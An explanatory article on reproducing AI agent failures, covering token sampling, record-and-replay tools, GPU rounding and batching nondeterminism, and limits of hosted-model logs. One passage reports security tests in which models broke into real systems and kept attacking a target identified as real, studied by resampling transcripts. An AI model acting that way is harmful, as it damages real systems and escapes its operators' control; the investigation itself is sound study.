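# Exact replay of AI failures, and what prevents it

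## What it means to replay an AI failure

Replaying an AI failure means running an AI system again so that an earlier mistake recurs and engineers can study it. The practice comes from software debugging, where programmers have long recorded faulty runs so that they can repeat them. It is harder to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools to take actions such as reading files, searching the web or issuing refunds. Chawla and Koul (2026) write in *Chronicle* that reproducing the failure is often the hardest step in correcting an agent. An agent's failure is usually a chain of model outputs, tool results and routing decisions rather than one wrong output, and a second run rarely follows the same chain.

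### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. What the model learned in training sits in its weights, a large set of numbers. Given the text so far, the model uses the weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

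$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust. Separate software, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. The calculation repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. At temperature 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The first option rises to 87 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45 percent at temperature 2. Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, so the agent would look up the order every time.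 Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the agent would deny the request about once in fifty tries.

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different token can change everything after it. In a chat this may only change the wording, but it can lead an agent to take a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects active customers in one run and active or pending customers in another.

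### The agent's loop

An agent wraps this token loop in a larger one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the larger loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder's contents. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before a final message ends the turn.

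Codex normally builds each new prompt by adding to the end of the old one, and it sends the full history with every request instead of relying on the server to store it. This helps an investigator, because a late prompt contains the earlier ones word for word. But when a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter set of items. Someone who kept only the original conversation would not have the text the model was given after that point.

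### Why fixed weights matter

A model's weights stay the same during use unless someone updates them, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and the text so far, apart from small numerical differences. Hydari and Iqbal note that training deliberately uses some randomness inside the network, such as dropout, which sets some internal values to zero at random, but that standard practice is to turn it off after training. An investigator who has the weights and the transcript can therefore cut the transcript just before the mistake and restart from there as many times as she likes.

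Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used this kind of replay in 2026 to investigate security tests in which its models had broken into real systems. One transcript ran to almost 1,900 actions. The investigators cut it at many points and at each cut asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its harmful plan, around action 70, about 88% of the answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. By action 250, only about 15% did. The investigators also varied the question's wording, and describing it as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%.

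A fixed-weight model can be tested repeatedly without earlier tests affecting later ones, but a human witness can't. Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) explain in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that viewing a lineup leaves the witness with a memory of the faces in it. The suspect's face then produces a stronger feeling of recognition at the next test, even if the suspect is innocent. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* recounts a Texas murder case in which a neighbor first described a white man with shoulder-length hair and did not pick Charles Don Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, from a photo lineup. At the trial the following year, she confidently identified Flores. By then, no one could test the memory she had before the lineup.

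Replay has the advantage of restoring the situation that produced the mistake. An investigator can then question the restored model, but its answers are newly generated text and may not accurately explain why it acted as it did. Anthropic found that the phrasing of a question influenced the answers, and that some answers contradicted others under follow-up questioning. Replay also requires weights that someone can copy, so it would not work for a hardware-bound AI, whose learned knowledge works only on the device that learned it.

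### Why a rerun can come out differently

The most obvious source of variation is the random draw in sampling, which is deliberate. Computers usually draw random numbers with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. A random seed is the number that sets the generator's starting point, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. To pick a token, the decoder can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and take the token whose range contains the drawn number. In the support example, looking up the order has a 64 percent probability and covers the range from 0 to 0.64. A draw of 0.70 falls just past that range, so the decoder picks the token for escalating the case. The same draw gives the same token every time, as long as the probabilities have not changed.

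However, the probabilities can change between runs. Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Each operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication, is carried out by a small program called a kernel. Servers process requests together in groups called batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which kernels add numbers, and therefore how the results round. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

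A rerun can also differ from the original because the outside world behaves differently. Someone may have edited a web page or a database record, and a service that answered the first time may time out the second. If the agent deleted a file in the original run, the file will be missing in the rerun. Fixing the random seed and making the arithmetic reproducible don't prevent these differences, so the investigator has to restore the original environment or feed the agent the tool results from the original run.

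In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failures from systems in which several agents work together on web tasks, all at temperature zero. Restarting the whole task reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts. Replaying the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen point, then running live from there, raised the rate to 80.78%. The original failure recurred in all three attempts for 41.42% of cases with a full restart and 52.43% with partial replay. Because temperature zero removes random sampling, the likely causes of the variation are numerical differences and changes in the outside world, though these figures do not separate them. Most reruns that missed the original failure probably failed in some other way, since restarting the task, with or without feedback on the failed attempt, solved at most 6.90% of the cases within three tries.

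### Four meanings of "reproduce"

In an invented example set in 2026, a user asks an agent to delete last year's backup. The agent lists the folder and finds two names, backup-2025 and backup-2026. It then writes a command to delete backup-2026, the only current copy, and the software runs the command. Finally, the agent tells the user that last year's backup is gone. To keep the example simple, the whole error lies in one token, "2026" where "2025" should have been. An engineer who says she has reproduced this failure could mean any of four things.

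She may mean a *bit-exact replay*, a rerun in which every intermediate number matches the original. It lets her see what the machine computed, including the scores of "2025" and "2026" at the moment of the error. If "2026" scored only slightly higher, a different rounding might have saved the backup. If the gap was wide, she can set rounding aside and ask why the model scored the wrong file so much higher. If her numbers don't match the original ones, her account of the first run is missing something, such as a different kernel or a hardware fault.

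A *token-exact replay* is a rerun that produces the same text, whether or not the intermediate numbers match. Under greedy decoding, a score of 2.5001 instead of 2.5000 makes no difference as long as the same token still scores highest. Once the same input and settings reliably lead to the deletion, the engineer can reproduce the failure on demand and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the request. She can still use sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for serving language models, that accepts a seed with each request and gives repeatable output even at temperatures above zero.

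*Playback* reruns the surrounding software without calling the model. The software receives the recorded responses of the model and the tools, so the command to delete backup-2026 arrives as it did the first time. The engineer can see how the rest of the system handled the command, such as whether it skipped a confirmation step that should have stopped the deletion. She can't tell from this why the model produced the command, because the recording would supply "2026" even if she had since installed a better model. Chawla and Koul tested playback on six recorded incidents, including the deletion of a production file. Their tool made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. The incidents used simulated model responses, so the result supports the playback mechanism but doesn't show how well a live model would repeat itself.

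The fourth possibility is *resampling*, which means restarting the model many times from one point in the record to see how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the engineer restarts the agent 1,000 times from just after the folder listing, with the original sampling settings. If it picks the wrong backup 3 times, the user was unlucky. If it does so 700 times, the model regularly misreads the request, and other users will have the same trouble. A single transcript looks the same in both cases. Resampling can also show that a good outcome was unusual. One of Anthropic's research models stopped attacking a target after it identified the target as real, but when investigators resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the other continuations.

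The result of resampling depends heavily on where it starts. If the agent had already written a plan to remove backup-2026, restarting it at the delete command would give the same bad result nearly every time, and the engineer might blame the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) argues that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it.

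### What counts as a match

Whether a failure has recurred also depends on what the engineer compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the model's code in a fresh copy of the apps. They counted a run as reproduced if its printed output, its changes to the databases and the evaluator's verdict all matched the original. By that standard, they reproduced 42 of the 71 runs, or 68 when they reset the random number generator before every step.

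Most of the gap came from trivial differences in printed text. In 25 of the runs that didn't match, the first difference was in the printed expiry of a login credential. When Liu and Lu ignored printed text and compared only the databases and the verdict, the two counts were 66 and 70. When they compared only the verdict, both counts were 70, with one run unresolved.

Strict checks can also miss differences between reconstructions. In one case, two reconstructions passed all the tests even though their random number generators were at different positions. When Liu and Lu sent both the same password-reset request, the replies matched, but each reconstruction wrote different data to its database. For the lost backup, it would probably be enough for the same file to disappear again. An engineer who wants to continue the run past that point, to see what the agent would have done next, has to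 restore much more.

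## Recording an agent's run and playing it back

Long before language models, programmers had to deal with failures that don't recur. *Execution replay and debugging*, a 2000 survey by Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, points out that attaching an ordinary debugger to a program changes the timing of its processes, which can change what the program does. In the remedy it surveys, software records a trace of the first run, then uses the trace to steer a second run along the same course.

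The standard example is rr, a free debugger that began at Mozilla and was developed for intermittent failures. A developer records a test repeatedly until it fails, then replays the failing run until she understands the failure.

O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain the principle behind it in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*. A processor that runs the same instructions on the same data almost always produces the same result. A tool can therefore draw a boundary around the program, record every input that crosses the boundary and any source of variation inside it, and re-execute the rest. In rr, the boundary lies between the program and the operating system. The main inputs are the results of system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, such as to read a file or tell the time. The timing of the operating system's interruptions also matters,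 so rr uses counters built into the processor to make each interruption arrive at the same point in the replay as in the recording.

During a replay, rr stops the program at the request to read the file, copies the recorded result into memory and lets the program continue, without reading the file again. It doesn't repeat changes to the disk either, so replaying a run that deleted a file doesn't delete it again. Recording and replay slow down programs that do little in parallel, such as Firefox running its tests, by less than a factor of two. Highly parallel programs slow down much more, because rr runs only one thread of a program at a time.

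### What to record

To replay an agent's run, developers can rerun only the software that runs the agent's loop and treat the model and tools as external. The recorder saves each model response and returns it during replay, as rr does with file reads, so the model's computation doesn't have to be repeated. To restart the live model from some point in the run, an engineer also needs a record of everything that went into the model.

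An exact replay first needs the same input tokens, which the messages in an application's log don't fully determine. Before the model runs, a prompt template joins the instructions, tool descriptions and messages into one sequence, with markers where each begins. Some templates also add other text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while comparing the same models' answers on three types of GPU in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The template for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, adds a date to the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, some runs had one date and some the next. Up to 37.60% of prompts then got different answers on different GPUs, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no divergence.

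This looked just like the hardware effect that Cooper and colleagues were studying. It also showed up as a difference between random seeds, and it affected both the unmodified system and the one they had built to remove hardware differences. They held the date constant in all their reported experiments. Two other models they tested have no date in their templates and did not have the problem. An engineer who had saved the tokens from both days could find the changed date by comparing the two lists, but if she had saved only the messages, the two days would look identical.

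The recorder should also save the model's version and the sampling settings, including the seed and the current position of the random number generator. A seed alone restores only the start of the sequence of random draws. To recompute the model's internal numbers, the engineer would also need details of the chip and the serving software.

After that, the recorder saves each exchange with the model and the tools. In SymTrace, which Luan and colleagues built for their replay experiments, the entry for a model call holds the messages, the model's configuration, the available tools, the expected response format and the response. The entry for a tool call holds the tool's name, its arguments and the result. For the agent that deleted the wrong backup, these entries would include the folder listing, the delete command and the message confirming the deletion.

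When several agents or tools work at once, the order in which they finish can affect the outcome. One agent might be checking which backup is current while another prepares the deletion. SymTrace records the dependencies between events and, separately, the order in which the events happened, because the dependencies alone may allow several orders.

Finally, the recorder has to save any summary that replaced part of the conversation, and the point at which the software substituted it. Suppose the user wrote early in a long session that backup-2026 was the only current copy, and the summary left this out. An engineer with the full conversation but not the summary would conclude that the model had ignored a warning, when in fact the warning was no longer in its prompt.

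### Four conditions for a faithful playback

A good recording isn't sufficient, because the software around it also has to behave as it did before. Luan and colleagues give four conditions:

1. The task, the starting state, the program's code and its configuration stay the same.
2. Given the same state, input and recorded result, the agent's software always takes the same next step.
3. The recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
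4. The playback software supplies a recorded result only after checking that the new request matches the original in position and content. It also checks each rebuilt step against the recording.

Playback calls neither the model nor the outside services, so they don't have to behave the same way twice. Memory addresses, network delays and clock times can also differ, as long as they don't affect the agent's software.

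A software update can break the first condition. Liu and Lu replayed failures from AppWorld's simulated apps but could not fully identify the Python setup used for the archived runs. Two replays differed from the originals only in the wording of Python's error messages, and a different Python version is a likely reason. Code that reads the clock or draws a random number without going through the recorder breaks the second condition.

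The fourth condition prevents the playback software from answering a request with the recorded result of a different one. If the engineer changed the code so that the agent listed a different folder first, playback without this condition would supply the old folder's contents, and the run would continue on false information. SymTrace stops at the first request that doesn't match, rather than searching ahead for a recorded result that fits. In its replays of 536 failures, every step it rebuilt from the recording passed this check. Most of these tests were short, however, because in 381 of them SymTrace rebuilt only two or three steps before the live model took over.

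Playback also leaves the outside world unchanged. The agent's software receives the recorded message that backup-2026 is gone, but playback doesn't delete the file. This is harmless as long as every later result also comes from the recording. Before letting the agent continue live, the engineer has to put the folder in the state it was in after the deletion, by restoring a snapshot or repeating the deletion on a copy. Otherwise, the agent may list the folder again and find backup-2026 still there.

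### Testing a correction on a recorded failure

Playing back a complete run shows what happened, but a developer will also want to know whether her fix would have prevented the failure. Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to test this. The developer marks the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent reaches one. In *cut-point replay*, she picks some of these steps to run live with new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded outputs for the rest.

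In one of their six test incidents, the request was to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the order tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. In the cut-point test, the model's first response comes from the recording, so the same order reaches the tool again. The tool and the model's second call then run live, so the model responds to whatever the tool now returns. The test fails with the original tool and passes with a version that limits the value of an order, because that version blocks the sale.

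The other five incidents, which include an oversized refund and an email to too many recipients, had the same result. Chawla and Koul compared this with a test that takes every output from the recording. The faulty code, the corrected code and a harmless edit all failed that test, because the tool never ran and the test used the recorded unsafe result each time.

They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see how many the tests would catch. The cut-point tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. Each recording tests only one input, so a tool that now blocks the 1,000-share sale may still mishandle a different order.

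Chronicle's 20 full playbacks gave identical results, as expected, since every output came from the recording and each agent had only three steps, with no loops, retries or parallel work. Only harder cases would show how well Chronicle works with ordinary agents. Its matching is also looser than SymTrace's. It counts how often the agent passes each marked point, so an extra loop stops the playback, but it can miss steps that change places. Recording added little time, a median of 23 microseconds per step, compared with about three seconds for calls to a small language model on a laptop.

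In all six incidents, the fix was a check in the tool, which playback can test using the model's recorded response. Playback doesn't show why the model gave that response. It also can't test a change to the prompt, because the recorded response answers the old one. Testing a new prompt requires running the model live.

### Matching text and matching state

In Liu and Lu's AppWorld study, more runs with repeated logins matched in full when the random number generator was reset before every step. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, 27 matched with the resets and only one matched without them. All 41 runs with at most one login matched either way.

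Liu and Lu removed most of the mismatches by ignoring the printed text. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they reran fixed code that would do the same thing regardless of the text. But a live agent reads the text and might act differently when it changes.

Checking only the text can miss differences in the databases. In four runs without the resets, the printed output and the verdict both matched the original, but the phone app's database held different data, including different password-reset codes. Liu and Lu sorted the database rows and compared them, so the mismatch wasn't just the same data saved in a different order.

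In another run, the text, databases and verdict all matched, but the login credentials still differed. The agent had logged in 20 times. AppWorld sets each credential's expiry time randomly, so every login produced the same credential with the resets and a new one without them. The difference didn't show in the output because the agent's code had printed only the first credential. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in both reconstructions. It logged out using the latest credential and tried to create a playlist using the first. With the resets, the two credentials were identical, so logging out had cancelled the first one too and the app refused the request. Without the resets, the app accepted the first credential and created the playlist.

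When the databases are exported also matters, because running AppWorld's evaluator changed which copy of a database the export tool read from. Liu and Lu saved the databases before the evaluation. If they had exported them afterward, they would have rejected 10 of the 68 runs that matched with the resets.

### What a customer of a hosted model can record

Many companies send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running the model themselves. They can keep a complete record of the messages and settings they send, the responses they receive and the results of their own tools, which is enough for playback. For some models, they can also record how likely each output token was. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, describes an option that returns this probability and those of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at the same position.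 In the backup example, this could show how close the model came to writing "2025".

But she can't record the exact prompt. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says every message takes up a few extra tokens for hidden formatting, which may change. She also can't read the model's raw reasoning, the text that many current models generate before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for models such as GPT-5.5, customers can get a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. OpenAI's software then drops any returned reasoning that it treats as irrelevant, so she can't tell what the model read even from a complete log of the requests.

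The encrypted copies are still worth keeping. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces accepted old reasoning blocks in new sessions, even under a different account, but rejected every block the experimenter had altered. A customer could therefore restart the model with its original reasoning, but could not read that reasoning or test the effect of changing part of it.

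Providers have also been withdrawing the settings that control randomness. OpenAI now marks its seed setting as deprecated (no longer recommended), along with the system fingerprint, a code in each response that helped customers notice changes to OpenAI's servers. In the forum post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complained that the company's newer interface, Responses, has no seed setting. The seed never guaranteed the same answer, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, so customers who use that version can't ask for greedy decoding.

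The model's name may not identify its weights either. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" in all their experiments, but they had no confirmation of which provider ran the model, or which revision. A customer can also let the provider run the agent's loop, as well as the model. In its release notes for September 10, 2026, OpenAI announced a test version of a service in which it manages the agent's session and shortens the conversation when necessary. The customer then relies on OpenAI to tell them what it removed.

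### After a model's retirement

Providers regularly retire old models. Customers can still play back their recordings afterwards, but they can no longer resample the model or send it new prompts, because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30.

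OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model and three months' notice for specialized variants, but it may give only about two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 are due to shut down on December 11, 2026. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) shut down with the model they started from. Some customers may be able to keep a model running longer by arranging dedicated capacity. Otherwise, a company that learns of a failure months later may be unable to run the model again.

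Stored prompts can disappear in the same way. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompts, which customers stored on its servers and called by an identifier. Anyone who logged only the identifier would then need another copy of the prompt to know what the model read.

A developer can retire a model and still keep its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has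 set no date. Until then, its own investigators could restart a retired model from a customer's transcript, but the customer could not. To recreate the original conditions, the investigators would also need the old prompt template and serving software. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep copies of the weights, template and software.

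## Why the same request can give a different answer

An engineer who has kept the weights, the prompt template and the serving software can still get a different answer to the same request. This happens even with greedy decoding, because of how computers round numbers and how servers group requests.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models compute mostly with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1000 and round the result, 1004, to 1000. Adding another 4 would give 1000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1000 plus 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. The same three numbers give different sums because the first calculation rounds away each 4.

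Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is non-associative, which means that the grouping of additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines showed this by adding eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different results.

Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that is slightly less precise than the three-digit decimals above. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as 1.0. The 32-bit format FP32 stores it with an error of less than one ten-millionth, but needs twice the memory and still rounds.

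### From server load to a different token

Most of the sums a model computes to generate a token are in matrix multiplications, where each output number is the sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU divides this work among its cores, usually more than a hundred. A large batch has enough sums for every core to compute whole ones, but with a small batch some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results.

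This changes the order of addition. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets 1000. If one core holds the 1000 while another adds 4 and 4, the combined result is 1010.

The batch size can also affect the order of additions within a part. GPUs have special units that multiply blocks of numbers in a single instruction, and different instructions may add the products in different orders. According to Thinking Machines, the fastest kernels for a batch of one usually don't use these units. Normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the model, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, also contain long sums. The result of attention can also depend on whether the server processes a long prompt in one pass or in several.

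*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how these differences reach the user. A server adds requests to the batch as they arrive, so the batch size varies with traffic. The batch size sets the dimensions of the matrices, and the software uses those dimensions to choose a kernel and how many parts to split each sum into. These choices determine the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The rounding differences pass through the model's layers and slightly change the scores and probabilities of the possible next tokens. If the top two tokens have close enough scores, they change places, and greedy decoding picks the other one.

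Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of batch size on rounding. Using NVIDIA's standard library, they multiplied the same row of numbers by the same matrix at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. The result for that row at all eleven larger sizes differed from the result at batch size 1. This held for all three GPU types and all six matrix shapes they tried.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that adding other requests to a batch generally changed the first request's numbers, but the text of those requests never made a difference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a limited capacity, the tokens in one user's request can affect which subnetworks process another's.

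The effect can also disappear at certain text lengths and batch sizes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on texts of various lengths, alone and in batches. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried made any difference. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that her server was batch-invariant.

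### The thread-order explanation

A common explanation for varying answers is timing rather than batch size. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, in which thread scheduling determines the order.

The order in which GPU threads finish is not the main reason the same request can give different answers. If it were, repeating one calculation on one chip would give varying results. In September 2025, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result was identical, bit for bit. The threads may well have finished in a different order each time, but the kernel combined their results in a fixed order.

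Adding to a shared total in order of arrival requires an operation called an atomic add. Thinking Machines found that the forward pass, which calculates the scores for the next token, typically contains no atomic adds. However, Cankaya later found them in a kernel for some models with weights compressed to integers. Kernel developers can usually avoid atomic adds with little loss of performance by having each core compute whole sums or by combining the partial results in a fixed order.

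Experiments by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty suggest that batching, rather than random thread timing, causes the differences. They ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch. In every valid experiment, the two solo runs agreed on every token, while batching changed some tokens. If random thread timing were the cause, the solo runs should have differed too.

Most servers therefore have run-to-run determinism, because the same batch gives the same bits, but they lack batch invariance, so the answer to a request can change with the batch size. This helps an investigator, who could never record the timing of thousands of threads, because whoever runs the server can log the batch size. Customers can't see the batch size, so the answers still appear to them to vary at random.

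### Near-ties

Most rounding differences are far too small to change a token. In the three models that Cooper and colleagues studied, the median gap between the two highest token scores was between 4 and 19. A gap of 4 means the leading token is about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. With the models in BF16, switching to a different type of GPU typically shifted the gap by only about 0.06. But at about 1% of positions the gap was less than 0.1, so a small shift there can change the token.

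In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced the same text until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first run, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the second, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have".

These figures make it possible to work out how little had changed. Under the formula that turns scores into probabilities, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. At temperature 1, the gap in the first run was

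$$\ln\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 0.125$$

and in the second run it was almost zero. BF16 can't represent every number, and between 16 and 32 the numbers it can represent are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, one of them had only to move by a single rounding step. The same figure turns up elsewhere. When Cooper and colleagues compared types of GPU in BF16, the median gap at the first differing token was 0.125, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found the same median for tokens that changed with batch size.

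A finer number format makes such changes rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, over 32,640 positions alone and in a batch of 32, using three formats:

| Format | Binary digits after the first | Smallest change in the gap | Tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

Each extra binary digit of precision halves the size of the rounding steps. BF16 has three fewer of these digits than FP16, so its rounding steps should be eight times as large, and the measured changes differed by a factor of exactly eight.

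*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changes a token in five larger models, all running in BF16. The rates were between 0.3% and 1.3%, counting only positions before the outputs diverged. In four of the models, the token that would otherwise have appeared was always among the three with the highest scores. In the fifth, a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, that token was outside the top 50 in about 10% of the changes, so near-ties don't explain every case.

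Chu and colleagues also examined whether rounding errors build up as the text gets longer, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, by comparing the values the model stores for each token with those from a reference run. The differences stayed at about the same low level until the first changed token, then jumped at least twelvefold. This suggests that long answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, not because rounding errors accumulate.

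### How small risks add up

Even if each token is very unlikely to change, a long text gives the change many chances to happen. If every token has the same independent chance *e* of flipping to another token, the chance that a text of *n* tokens diverges somewhere is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of divergence is about 63%. A text of 100 tokens would diverge about 10% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens nearly always. These values are illustrative. At the rates Chu and colleagues measured, half of all texts would diverge within about 50 to 230 tokens.

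Cooper and colleagues tested a version of this formula. They estimated the chance of a flip from the sizes of the gaps and of the rounding differences between GPU types, then predicted how many answers would diverge. Across 18 combinations of model, test and computing method, the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate. That is fairly close, given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

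In a real text, however, the risk is concentrated at a few positions. In the Thinking Machines experiment, 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the others in this section, produced 80 different texts from the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits brought the number of different texts to 80.

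Before that first split, the model had made 102,000 token choices without a difference. If each choice had a constant 0.001 risk of differing, about a hundred would have differed. After the split, the most common version of the text appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 runs, so two runs chosen at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. When Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

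### After the first different token

Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is in New York City, but even a harmless change of wording gives the model a different text to continue from. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests per second, with every answer fixed at 512 tokens. The two versions of an answer commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. But after the first difference, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

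Yuan and colleagues measured how GPU setup and batch size affect test results. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation across configurations was up to 9% for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length, so some configurations differed by more than that.

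The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth more than three percentage points of accuracy. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is still enough to matter when researchers compare two models with similar scores. Even when the average stays nearly the same, many individual answers can change, including the one an investigator is interested in.

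The models that weren't trained to reason at length varied less. Their accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of less than 2 points, and the length of their answers varied by about 100 to 200 tokens. Token limits explain part of the difference in length, because Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares repeated runs of coding agents. At temperature zero, the runs first differed at a median of token 56 for one model and token 32 for another. With the usual random sampling, they differed sooner, at tokens 5 and 9. In both settings, the runs diverged within the first 1% of their length, and even at temperature zero the agents went on to try fundamentally different solutions.

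### Measurements on newer models

Yuan and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. More recent experiments by Cooper and colleagues also used small models, but separated the effect of batching from that of hardware. They ran three models on four sets of problems with greedy decoding, keeping the GPU the same and changing only the seed. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so any difference had to come from how the server grouped the requests. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, between 6% and 25% of the comparisons gave different texts.

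That is less than the rates of Chu and colleagues would suggest for answers of this length, probably because they compared each batched run with a reference that did its sums in a different order throughout. Cooper and colleagues compared two ordinary runs with the same maximum batch size. The gap between the top two scores was identical, to the last bit, at 95% to 99% of positions. An engineer who reruns a failure under conditions close to the original can therefore expect fewer differences than an engineer who moves it from a busy server to an idle one.

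In the other two combinations, no texts differed. Both used AIME, whose 30 problems fit into a single batch of 32, so batch sizes were probably the same in every run. Constant batch sizes can't fully explain the identical texts, because the third model gave different texts in 18% of comparisons on the same problems.

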